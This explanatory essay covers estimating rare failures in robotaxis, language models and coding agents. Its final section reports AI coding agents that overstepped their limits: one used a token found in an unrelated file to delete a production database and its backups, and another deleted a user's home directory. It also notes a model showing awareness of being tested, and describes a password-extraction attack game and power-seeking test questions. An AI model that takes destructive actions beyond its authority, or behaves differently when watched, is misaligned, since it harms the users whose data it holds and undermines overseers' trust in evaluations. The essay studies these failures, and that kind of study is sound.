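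Weather can cause the same problem on a road where the cars already drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water and slowed down, but it kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this behaviour, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A recall can consist entirely of changes that the company makes remotely. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the domain by using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

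That reduced the risk but did not remove it. A month later Waymo paused its service in Atlanta after flash floods caught several cars, one of which had to be recovered, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Excluding floods from the operating domain protects the cars only to the extent that forecasts are accurate.

Construction zones proved harder still. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 occasions in April and May on which its cars entered freeway construction zones:

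| Date | Place | Cars that entered |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |

Waymo's cars drove past signs that closed ramps in Phoenix and between cones that closed a lane in the Bay Area. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

The thirteen entries fell on only three dates, which also casts doubt on RAND's formula, because it treats miles as independent trials. Thousands of cars run the same software, so one unusual closure can mislead every car that passes it, just as the signal fault wrecks every delivery robot on the line that day. A million miles driven past one closure therefore provide much less evidence about safety than a million miles spread over many closures.

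The total number of construction zones is also misleading, because it appears to include roadworks on city streets, while the failures were all on freeways. Waymo told Fox Business that its cars drive through more than 10,000 zones a day, which makes about 380,000 between 11 April and 18 May. Measured against that total, the 13 entries amount to one failure in 29,000. The cars would have met far fewer zones on freeways, so their failure rate there must have been much higher.

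In May, Waymo suspended freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Waymo then changed its software so that cars recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they may be in one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and all those in driverless use had the new software by 29 June. Waymo says it first returned to the freeways on 25 June, but Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) gives late July as the start of a gradual return.

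Even after the fix, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in every other market too. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department's judgement that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

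Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. If so, they don't affect the 95% reduction in serious crashes. The department was counting how often a car went where people were working on the road. Such entries are much more common than deaths, so counting them can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. But to calculate expected deaths from them, we would need to estimate how often an entry ends in a collision, and nobody can do that from entries that all ended safely.

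A crash record can also miss the danger of driving past stopped school buses. Smart Cities Dive mentions Waymo cars that did this, which is illegal because children may be crossing. If one such pass in 1,000 hit a child, there would still be a 98% chance that 20 passes hurt no one. Miles driven at night or in the school holidays make the record longer without testing this behaviour.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, which is not a finding of fault, and a human driver might have hit the child too. But an average over all streets and hours can't show whether the software drives carefully enough outside a school during drop-off.

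### Old miles and new software

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. Waymo pools the miles of all its versions. The company argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also pool systems from several manufacturers.

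Pooling miles across software versions can show whether Waymo's service has prevented injuries so far, but a passenger today wants to know about the current version. Suppose a version runs for eight weeks, at 4 million miles a week, before the next one replaces it. Human drivers would have about seven serious crashes over those 32 million miles, so a record of none or one would be good evidence that this version causes fewer. Even with no deaths, the same miles could only show that the death rate is below 9.4 per 100 million miles, which is about nine times the human rate. At that mileage, a company that updates its software every two months can't collect enough miles to measure the death rate of any one version.

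Miles driven by earlier versions still provide some evidence about the current one, because successive versions share most of their design and training. How much evidence they provide depends on what changed. The remedy for construction zones changed the priority of one hazard over others, and a change like that can affect how the car behaves even where there is no construction.

### Testing the dangerous moments first

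Before launch there are no driverless miles to count, so developers use scenario-based testing. They build a catalogue of dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and run the car through each one in simulation or on a closed track. Waymo's reconstructions of the Chandler crashes are an example. These tests show which situations the car can and can't handle, but developers can't calculate a crash rate from them unless they also know how often each situation occurs.

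Accelerated testing adds those frequencies. Suppose that another driver cuts in sharply once every 100,000 miles, and that in 1 of every 1,000 such cases the robotaxi brakes too late and somebody dies. That is one fatal crash per 100 million miles. In a simulator, the tester can make other cars cut in once every mile. A fatal crash then happens about every 1,000 miles, and the tester counts each one as 1/100,000 of a crash. This is importance sampling, applied to the other drivers instead of the starting positions. In 300,000 simulated miles there are about 300 fatal crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 11%. The same precision would take 30 billion miles on real roads.

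Shuo Feng and colleagues published an ambitious version in *Nature* in 2023. They used reinforcement learning to train the simulated drivers around the test car to choose dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments, and kept only the critical moments in the training data. They then drove a real car on test tracks among these simulated drivers, and reported that the evaluation took 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer miles than ordinary driving would have.

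Statisticians can object that such an estimate is less certain than its margin of error suggests. In the example, the rate of one sharp cut-in per 100,000 miles comes from outside the test. If the true rate is one per 20,000 miles, the death rate is five times as high as the tester reports, but the margin of error is still 11%. Simulating more miles would shrink that margin but wouldn't correct the cut-in rate.

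The weights can also become unstable when a dangerous situation develops over many steps. Suppose that at each of 20 moments, a nearby driver does something aggressive with probability 10% on real roads and 20% in the test. A run in which the driver is aggressive every time gets a weight of about one in a million, while a run in which the driver is always calm gets a weight of about 10. If the robotaxi unexpectedly crashes in one of the calm runs, that crash counts as much as about ten million crashes in runs where the driver is always aggressive, and the estimate jumps. Changing the other drivers' behaviour only at critical moments, as Feng and colleagues do, limits this problem if the program correctly identifies those moments.

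Reweighting cannot account for a situation that the simulator lacks. In a simulator without freeway closures, Waymo's software could not have failed as it did in Phoenix, however aggressively the simulated drivers behaved.

The case for accelerated testing doesn't depend on it fully replacing road miles. Kalra and Paddock argued that road miles can't show before launch whether a car is safe enough, because a developer that drove 275 million miles on public roads to find out would already be exposing people to the risk it was trying to measure. They recommended combining simulation, scenario tests and small pilot services, with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then. Waymo likewise approves each software version through a separate safety review and uses its crash record as a check afterwards.

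Waiting for certainty also allows crashes that the cars could have prevented. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents one serious crash about every eight days at its current mileage. It cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars early, when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, prevents more harm than waiting until they are much safer. This argument is strongest for roads like those where the cars already have a record, and weaker for new kinds of road, where the size of the benefit is still unknown.

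Minor crashes are frequent enough to help test the simulator. If a developer predicts from simulation that the fleet will have 180 injury crashes over the next 270 million miles, it can soon compare that prediction with the actual count. If such predictions are accurate, the simulator's estimates of deaths deserve more trust, at least for crashes with the same causes.

### Do robotaxis accept the risk of a crash?

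A developer could train a car to accept a small risk of a crash in return for faster trips. The overtaking car that Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors described would learn to do this if the penalty for an accident were too low. Waymo's crash data don't show whether its software was trained this way. Its cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. One would expect that result from a system that heavily penalizes crashes, but a system that accepted a tiny risk could produce the same count. To tell which it is, an outsider would need the training objective and the logs of what the software predicted before each crash.

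The gap in the evidence on deaths fits the second explanation, a loss too rare for the sample, and more miles under the same conditions would close it. The floods and freeway closures look more like the third, conditions that the tests left out or covered too thinly, though Waymo does not describe its earlier tests in the recall reports. In construction zones, Waymo describes a car that avoided one hazard and drove into another. That is a mistake about where the danger lay, though Waymo's mention of misplaced priorities might suggest that the software had weighed the risk and accepted it.

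## Language models whose worst answers must be forecast from small tests

A language model is much cheaper to test than a robotaxi. Before launch, a developer can give it a million prompts (the messages that users type), and a harmful answer in a test usually hurts nobody. But a popular model gets far more use than a robotaxi does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed models process billions of prompts a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands.

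*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to help with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion contains about a hundred. By the rule of three, a test of a million prompts with no failures puts the failure rate below 3 in a million, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

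Counting failures ignores much of what a test can measure. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities that it computes, so the same prompt may lead to a refusal 999 times and to harmful instructions once. A tester who samples one answer will probably record a pass. Measuring the probability of harmful instructions can reveal the risk even when the sampled answer is a refusal.

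### Extending a line from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use these probabilities to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. If p is the probability that a prompt leads to the harmful answer, its risk score is

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a line can continue upwards without ever predicting a probability above 100%.

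The forecast relies on extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the average of many independent draws tends towards a bell curve, and the highest draw, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three shapes. Scores with a fixed upper limit can lead to one shape, and very heavy tails, such as the Pareto distribution's, lead to another. Bell curves and exponential tails lead to the third, the Gumbel distribution.

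Jones and colleagues assume that risk scores belong to the Gumbel group. Let S be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Far enough into the tail, its logarithm is then close to a straight line:

log S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n prompts should score about as high as the level that one prompt in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

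ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has a p of 0.1%, and ψ on the fitted line rises by 1 each time the number of prompts grows a hundredfold.

| Number of prompts | ψ of the riskiest prompt | Its probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | −0.93 | 8% |
| 10 million | 0.07 | 39% |
| 1 billion | 1.07 | 71% |

Each step divides −log p by e, about 2.72. On the same line, the tenth-riskiest test prompt has a p of about 1 in 90,000. If a straight line were fitted to log p instead, p would rise 88-fold for every tenfold increase in prompts and reach an impossible 780% at 100,000 prompts.

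The ten riskiest prompts cover only a tenfold range of rarity, from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the forecast for ten million prompts extends the line another 10,000-fold. If ψ actually rises by 0.8 per hundredfold increase instead of 1, the correct forecast is 25% instead of 39%. If it rises by 1.2, the correct forecast is 53%.

### Forecasts for dangerous chemicals and power-seeking answers

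Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts that asked for the instructions in different ways. They then measured the probability that the model under test would answer with one particular harmful sentence, a measurement that takes a single pass through the network. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

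The forecasts used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, did worse. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

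The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than these figures suggest. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average.

One fixed sentence is also a narrow definition of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key word from the instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time. The keyword test is closer to what a developer needs to know, but so much sampling takes a lot of computation.

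The method also worked on prompts that nobody had written to cause harm. Companies that build on a language model give it standing instructions, such as to act as a cheerful sales assistant, and some instructions may make bad decisions more likely. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Its advantage was much smaller when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The average errors in those cases were 14 points for the method and 18 for the bell curve.

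A developer may also want the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the overall chance is 63%. Forecasts of this overall chance from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for forecasts that used the bell curve.

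All these forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, because checking a billion prompts directly would cost too much. Test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Three reasons for a wrong forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, split the forecast error into parts to find out which ones a developer could reduce.

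The first part, the rank term, is noise that remains even when the tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,000 prompt, but its actual rarity varies from test to test and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The tenth-riskiest prompt averages one in 105, close to the assumed one in 100. The method therefore places the top scores closer together in rarity than they are, which makes the fitted line rise too fast. When the method uses 1,000 prompts from a straight tail to forecast for 100,000, its average forecast is about right for 460,000. This may explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. Different plotting positions (the rarity assigned to each rank) can remove the average error, but some noise remains.

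The curvature term appears when the tail bends. In the worked example, the forecast of 8% for 100,000 prompts assumed that ψ would rise by 1 over that range. If ψ rose by only 0.5, the true figure would be 1.5%, and if ψ rose by 1.5, it would be 21%. The forecast can be too high or too low depending on the model, so no fixed correction can remove the error for every model.

The occupancy term appears when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 contains a string of odd characters that gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment of 100,000 contains about five. The developer, seeing only ordinary prompts, forecasts that the worst prompt in deployment will have an 8% chance of getting a harmful answer, when the true figure is at least 90%.

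Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts, using 85,601 messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They based the risk score on the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word from a blocklist. They tested eleven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, made forecasts from 44 prompts, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new samples. For every model, the median forecast was too low at at least some deployment sizes. The table shows the largest median shortfall for each model, with model sizes in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters.

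| Qwen3 model | Forecast too low by a factor of | Gemma 3 model | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
| 32B | 19 | | |

Only two of the eleven are within a factor of ten. But these results are for each model's worst deployment size, and a test of 44 prompts is very small. In a related analysis of Qwen3-0.6B with a similar score, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average when based on 1,000 test prompts, but too high when based on 5,000 or 25,000. Always raising the forecast therefore wouldn't fix the method. An offensive first word is also a poor measure of harm, as Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge.

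### Training a model so that its worst failures can be forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to reduce forecast errors, since the shape of its tail depends on its weights. The usual approach is to improve the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small group, which represents the test, and a large one, which represents deployment. They fit the line to the small group, compare it with the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error.

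Training on this error alone would be dangerous, because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore stops training from directly pushing up a prompt's risk score, and it penalises changes to the model's other behaviour.

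They tried this on a password game. The model's standing instructions contain a secret password and an order never to reveal it, and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. Most prompts are moderately effective tricks, but about 0.3% end in a string of tokens that a search program has optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others.

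Forecastability training reduced the forecasts' squared error about 60-fold. Training the model to lower the risk of every prompt and correcting the original forecasts with a fitted formula each reduced it less than sixfold. The error is measured on a logarithmic scale and then squared, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical miss about eight times smaller on that scale. A forecast that was off by a factor of 100 would then be off by a factor of about 1.8.

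A more accurate forecast matters less in this experiment than that number suggests. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the password was safe however accurate the forecast was. Forecastability training also did less damage to ordinary behaviour. Its models answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, compared with 0 to 9 for the models trained only to lower risk.

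The second experiment used an agent that moves through a small grid towards a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. A test of 96 layouts contains 0.15 trap-filled layouts on average, and a deployment of 1,920 contains about three. The risk score is the agent's expected regret, the difference between the best possible total reward and the agent's own.

| Method | Reduction in squared error | With a fitted correction as well |
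|---|---|---|
| Original agent | none | 6-fold |
| Direct return maximisation | 15-fold | 26-fold |
| Forecastability training | 14-fold | 52-fold |

Ordinary training to maximise reward made the agent's worst failures as easy to forecast as forecastability training did. On this measure, the two methods differed only in the fitted correction. Forecastability training reduced the agent's worst regret more, by a factor of 3.5 compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

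Schwarzer and Niekum offer a gentler version for developers who want an accurate forecast without changing the model much. It limits how far each risk score and the spread of the tail can move. It reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, which roughly halves the typical error. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of WildChat prompts kept out of training. But every one of those sets included at least one prompt that became riskier, in the worst case by a factor of about ten.

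In an earlier attempt on WildChat, training improved the forecasts and nearly eliminated the risk of an offensive word, but most of the model's replies to ordinary prompts consisted of asterisks. The penalty for changing the model applied only to the first token it generated, which normally opens a section of private reasoning. Training completely changed the first token of the actual reply, which comes later. The reward didn't account for the loss of normal replies, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence for their method.

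A model trained against the first token might similarly learn to leak the password later in its reply. To check for this, researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several four-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came after the first token, while the trained models leaked it in none.

The method takes a lot of computation because it needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts during training. A developer who already has those scores can look up the worst one without a forecast, so the method is most useful when similar small tests will follow. The largest model in these experiments had eight billion parameters. In the first run on that model, the method reduced the squared error only 1.44-fold, partly because the model already leaked the password on many test prompts. With stricter instructions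 and new attacks, the reduction was at least 131-fold at all four model sizes, so the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

### Searching for the rare output instead

The tests of simulated robots used importance sampling, which runs dangerous cases more often and then reweights the results. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied it to three very small language models to estimate how often a random prompt would make a given token the model's most likely next token. Wu and Hilton picked tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and established the true rates with about 4.3 billion random prompts per case. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate the rate. With so few random prompts, a one-in-a-billion token has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of appearing even once.

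One importance-sampling method calculates which tokens in the prompt make the model more likely to produce the target, and samples those tokens more often. Another takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that make the target more likely.

Wu and Hilton compared this with extrapolation from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Their main version records the activations just before the output for 65,536 random prompts. It splits each set of activations into two parts, one in a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion combinations, and counts how many would produce the target token. The count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

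Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat random testing. But importance sampling has to search for prompts that produce the target, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not know in practice.

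Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the search into stages instead. A one-in-a-billion event can be reached through nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. Their program finds activations that reach the first stage, makes altered copies of them, keeps the copies that reach the second, and so on. It then multiplies the estimated chances together. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged search beat Wu and Hilton's older extrapolation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate.

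Importance sampling estimates how often a failure occurs, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst prompt is to cause one. Reweighting its results also requires the probability of each prompt in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they generated prompts by drawing tokens independently from known lists, but nobody has a formula for the probability of what users type. A successful search also produces many failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn could itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. Producing many failures may be acceptable when testing for an offensive word, but not when testing an agent with access to real systems.

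### When ordinary prompts carry no warning

Suppose two models give the same answers, with the same probabilities, to every common kind of prompt. One prompt in 100 million is of a rare kind that makes only the second model give a harmful answer. A test of a million prompts will almost certainly include no prompts of the rare kind, so the two models get identical scores. Any method that uses only those scores must make the same forecast for both, and that forecast will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

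The argument also applies to forecasts that don't use a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a generalized Pareto curve, which the program that trained option hedgers used to extrapolate its losses, can follow a bend in the tail but still cannot account for a kind of prompt missing from the test. Always predicting the worst would mean rejecting the safe model along with the dangerous one. A developer could also enlarge the test, but it would need about 300 million prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing kind.

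Developers can still forecast rare failures when a model's answers to common prompts give some sign of them. For example, a model that sometimes gives in to mild tricks may give in more often to strong ones. Forecastability training tries to create such a connection, but Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on the kinds of prompts they had trained on. A developer can also examine the network, since two models that behave differently on a rare prompt must differ in their weights. Wu and Hilton hope that extrapolating from activations will eventually help where searching for a bad prompt is too hard, though their current methods use only activations on sampled prompts.

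With language models, the difference between a loss too rare to appear in the sample and one absent from the test conditions is partly a matter of degree, because a dangerous kind of prompt can be present in the test but much rarer than in deployment. In one version of the password game, the test contained only the mildest family of tricks and deployment contained the others, and the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training removed most of this increase, but only because the researchers could train on samples of the deployment prompts.

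Rare prompts may also stop being rare. If one user finds a prompt that works and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it the same day, and a forecast based on last month's prompts will no longer apply. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring risk scores after launch and update the forecast as new prompts arrive. That would give early warning of a risk that grows gradually, but not of a new kind of prompt that already works when developers record its first high score.

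## Coding agents that deleted production data

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and sends requests to other companies' services, often with nobody watching. It can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer usually does damage only if somebody acts on it. In 2026, several users reported that an agent had deleted valuable data during a routine task. In the best-known case, the agent was supposed to be working on "staging", a separate copy of the system where programmers try out changes, rather than "production", the live system that the business runs on.

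### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

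1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the cloud equivalent of a disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token, a string of characters that lets a program log in, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
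4. It sent Railway a single request. Railway deleted the production database and its backups without asking for confirmation, all within nine seconds.

The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

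Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the nine-second figure and the claim that the project's settings included explicit safety rules. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

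Crane and Railway disagree about the token and the backups. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Crane also believed that the backups had disappeared with the volume, since Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable", and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy the company restored.

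### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Most headlines about the case quoted this reply, which Crane presents as the agent's admission "on the record".

A language model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next from the conversation so far. By this point the conversation presumably contained the deletion, the safety rules and a question from a distressed user, so an apology listing the broken rules was likely whatever had caused the deletion. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* similarly argues that a chatbot that has just contributed to a major mistake can't be expected to assign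 blame accurately.

The session log could be used to check part of the agent's reply, since it would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before sending the request. It can't show whether the agent "guessed", because that is a claim about the computation that led to the request. The reply also overstates the rules it quotes. One rule forbids destructive *git* commands, which change the stored history of a project's code. The agent instead deleted the volume through Railway's API, which surely violates the spirit of the rule but not its wording.

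Anyone with the log could run a better test by restarting the agent many times from just before the deletion, in a copy of the system, with the volume labeled "production" in half of the runs. If the agent deleted the volume only when the label was missing, a mistaken belief about the target would explain the deletion well. The "confession" would be wrong about the cause if the agent deleted the volume equally often with the label.

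### Reports from July to November

Later reports vary widely in how well anyone has verified them:

| Month in 2026 | Reported loss | Who says so | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | All 22 tables in the database of a personal website | The developer, in one Reddit post | Partial, from backups and other sources |
| September | 48,218 files in a live software project | A developer, in a Reddit post since deleted | No remote backup, and the file history was lost |
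| October | The finished edit of a Swedish television season | Anonymous sources, whom the broadcaster contradicts | Raw footage survived, but the backup failed |
| November | A law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes | The professor, under his own name | Restored through Dropbox |

The July case involved Claude Opus 5 and a database tool called Prisma. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent gave the live database's address to a command that needs a scratch database, which Prisma empties before use. In September, Claude Code was rebuilding a test environment that contained links to folders elsewhere on the machine. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. That article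 relies on TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, which relies on the deleted post, so the two articles count as one source.

The October case may not involve an agent's mistake. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent erased the season. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports three responses from the broadcaster TV4. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, then denied that one had acted independently, and finally blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff and not AI. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the programme director's remarks left some AI involvement possible. This case shouldn't count as evidence about agents without Mastiff's server logs.

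In November, Claude deleted the syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to update page numbers in some old notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent's apology, in which it blamed its own "carelessness". Claude Opus 5 had also blamed itself in July, after a quite different error, which is another reason to think we can learn little from the apologies.

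OpenAI, the developer of GPT-5.6, acknowledged that the model had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The users had turned on a mode that lets the model work outside its sandbox, which normally restricts what it can access. While trying to change a setting that holds a folder's location, the model deleted the user's entire home directory.

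### What developers' tests measure

Developers already test for this kind of behaviour and describe the tests in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a test of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids accidental destruction. According to The Decoder, the card for GPT-5.6 documents the model carrying out destructive actions instead of asking the user.

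In Anthropic's own test, the model is partway through a task, under time pressure, with no human to ask, and faces a problem that is hard to solve without side effects. Anthropic designed the situation to tempt the model into destroying something it has no authority to touch. The model also scores badly if it gives up before looking for a safe solution. Without that penalty, it could get a perfect score by refusing to do anything.

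The test closely resembles Crane's account, but it is simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, makes up the result of each command. This lets Anthropic include a production database without risking a real one, but the simulated system can only behave as Opus 4.6 expects. PocketOS's agent ran on the same model. If that agent misunderstood how Railway's volumes work, Opus 4.6 could make the same mistake when simulating Railway and report that production was unharmed, though a grader could still mark down the attempt.

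A model may also behave more carefully if it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic mentions "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in the card for Claude Opus 4.8.

The reported results suggest progress. Anthropic found reckless and destructive actions "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7, but reported that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took such actions in pursuit of a user's goals. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office settings.

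These comparisons rank models, but they don't show how often a model will delete a user's data. A model that halves the rate of deletions might have cut it from 2% to 1%, or from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. If a model passes 200 tests without destroying anything, the rule of three says, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%. If ordinary sessions were like the tests, that rate would mean about 15,000 destructive events in a million sessions. To lower the limit to one event in a million sessions, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

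Tests like Anthropic's can do better than this because they focus on dangerous moments. Suppose an agent meets a tempting obstacle in 1 session out of 1,000, and destructive actions happen only then. A million sessions contain 1,000 such moments, so the same 200 clean tests limit the number of destructive actions to 15. But the developer has to know how often the obstacles occur, and the tests have to include the kinds that matter, when it is easy to leave out a detail like a stray token in an unrelated file.

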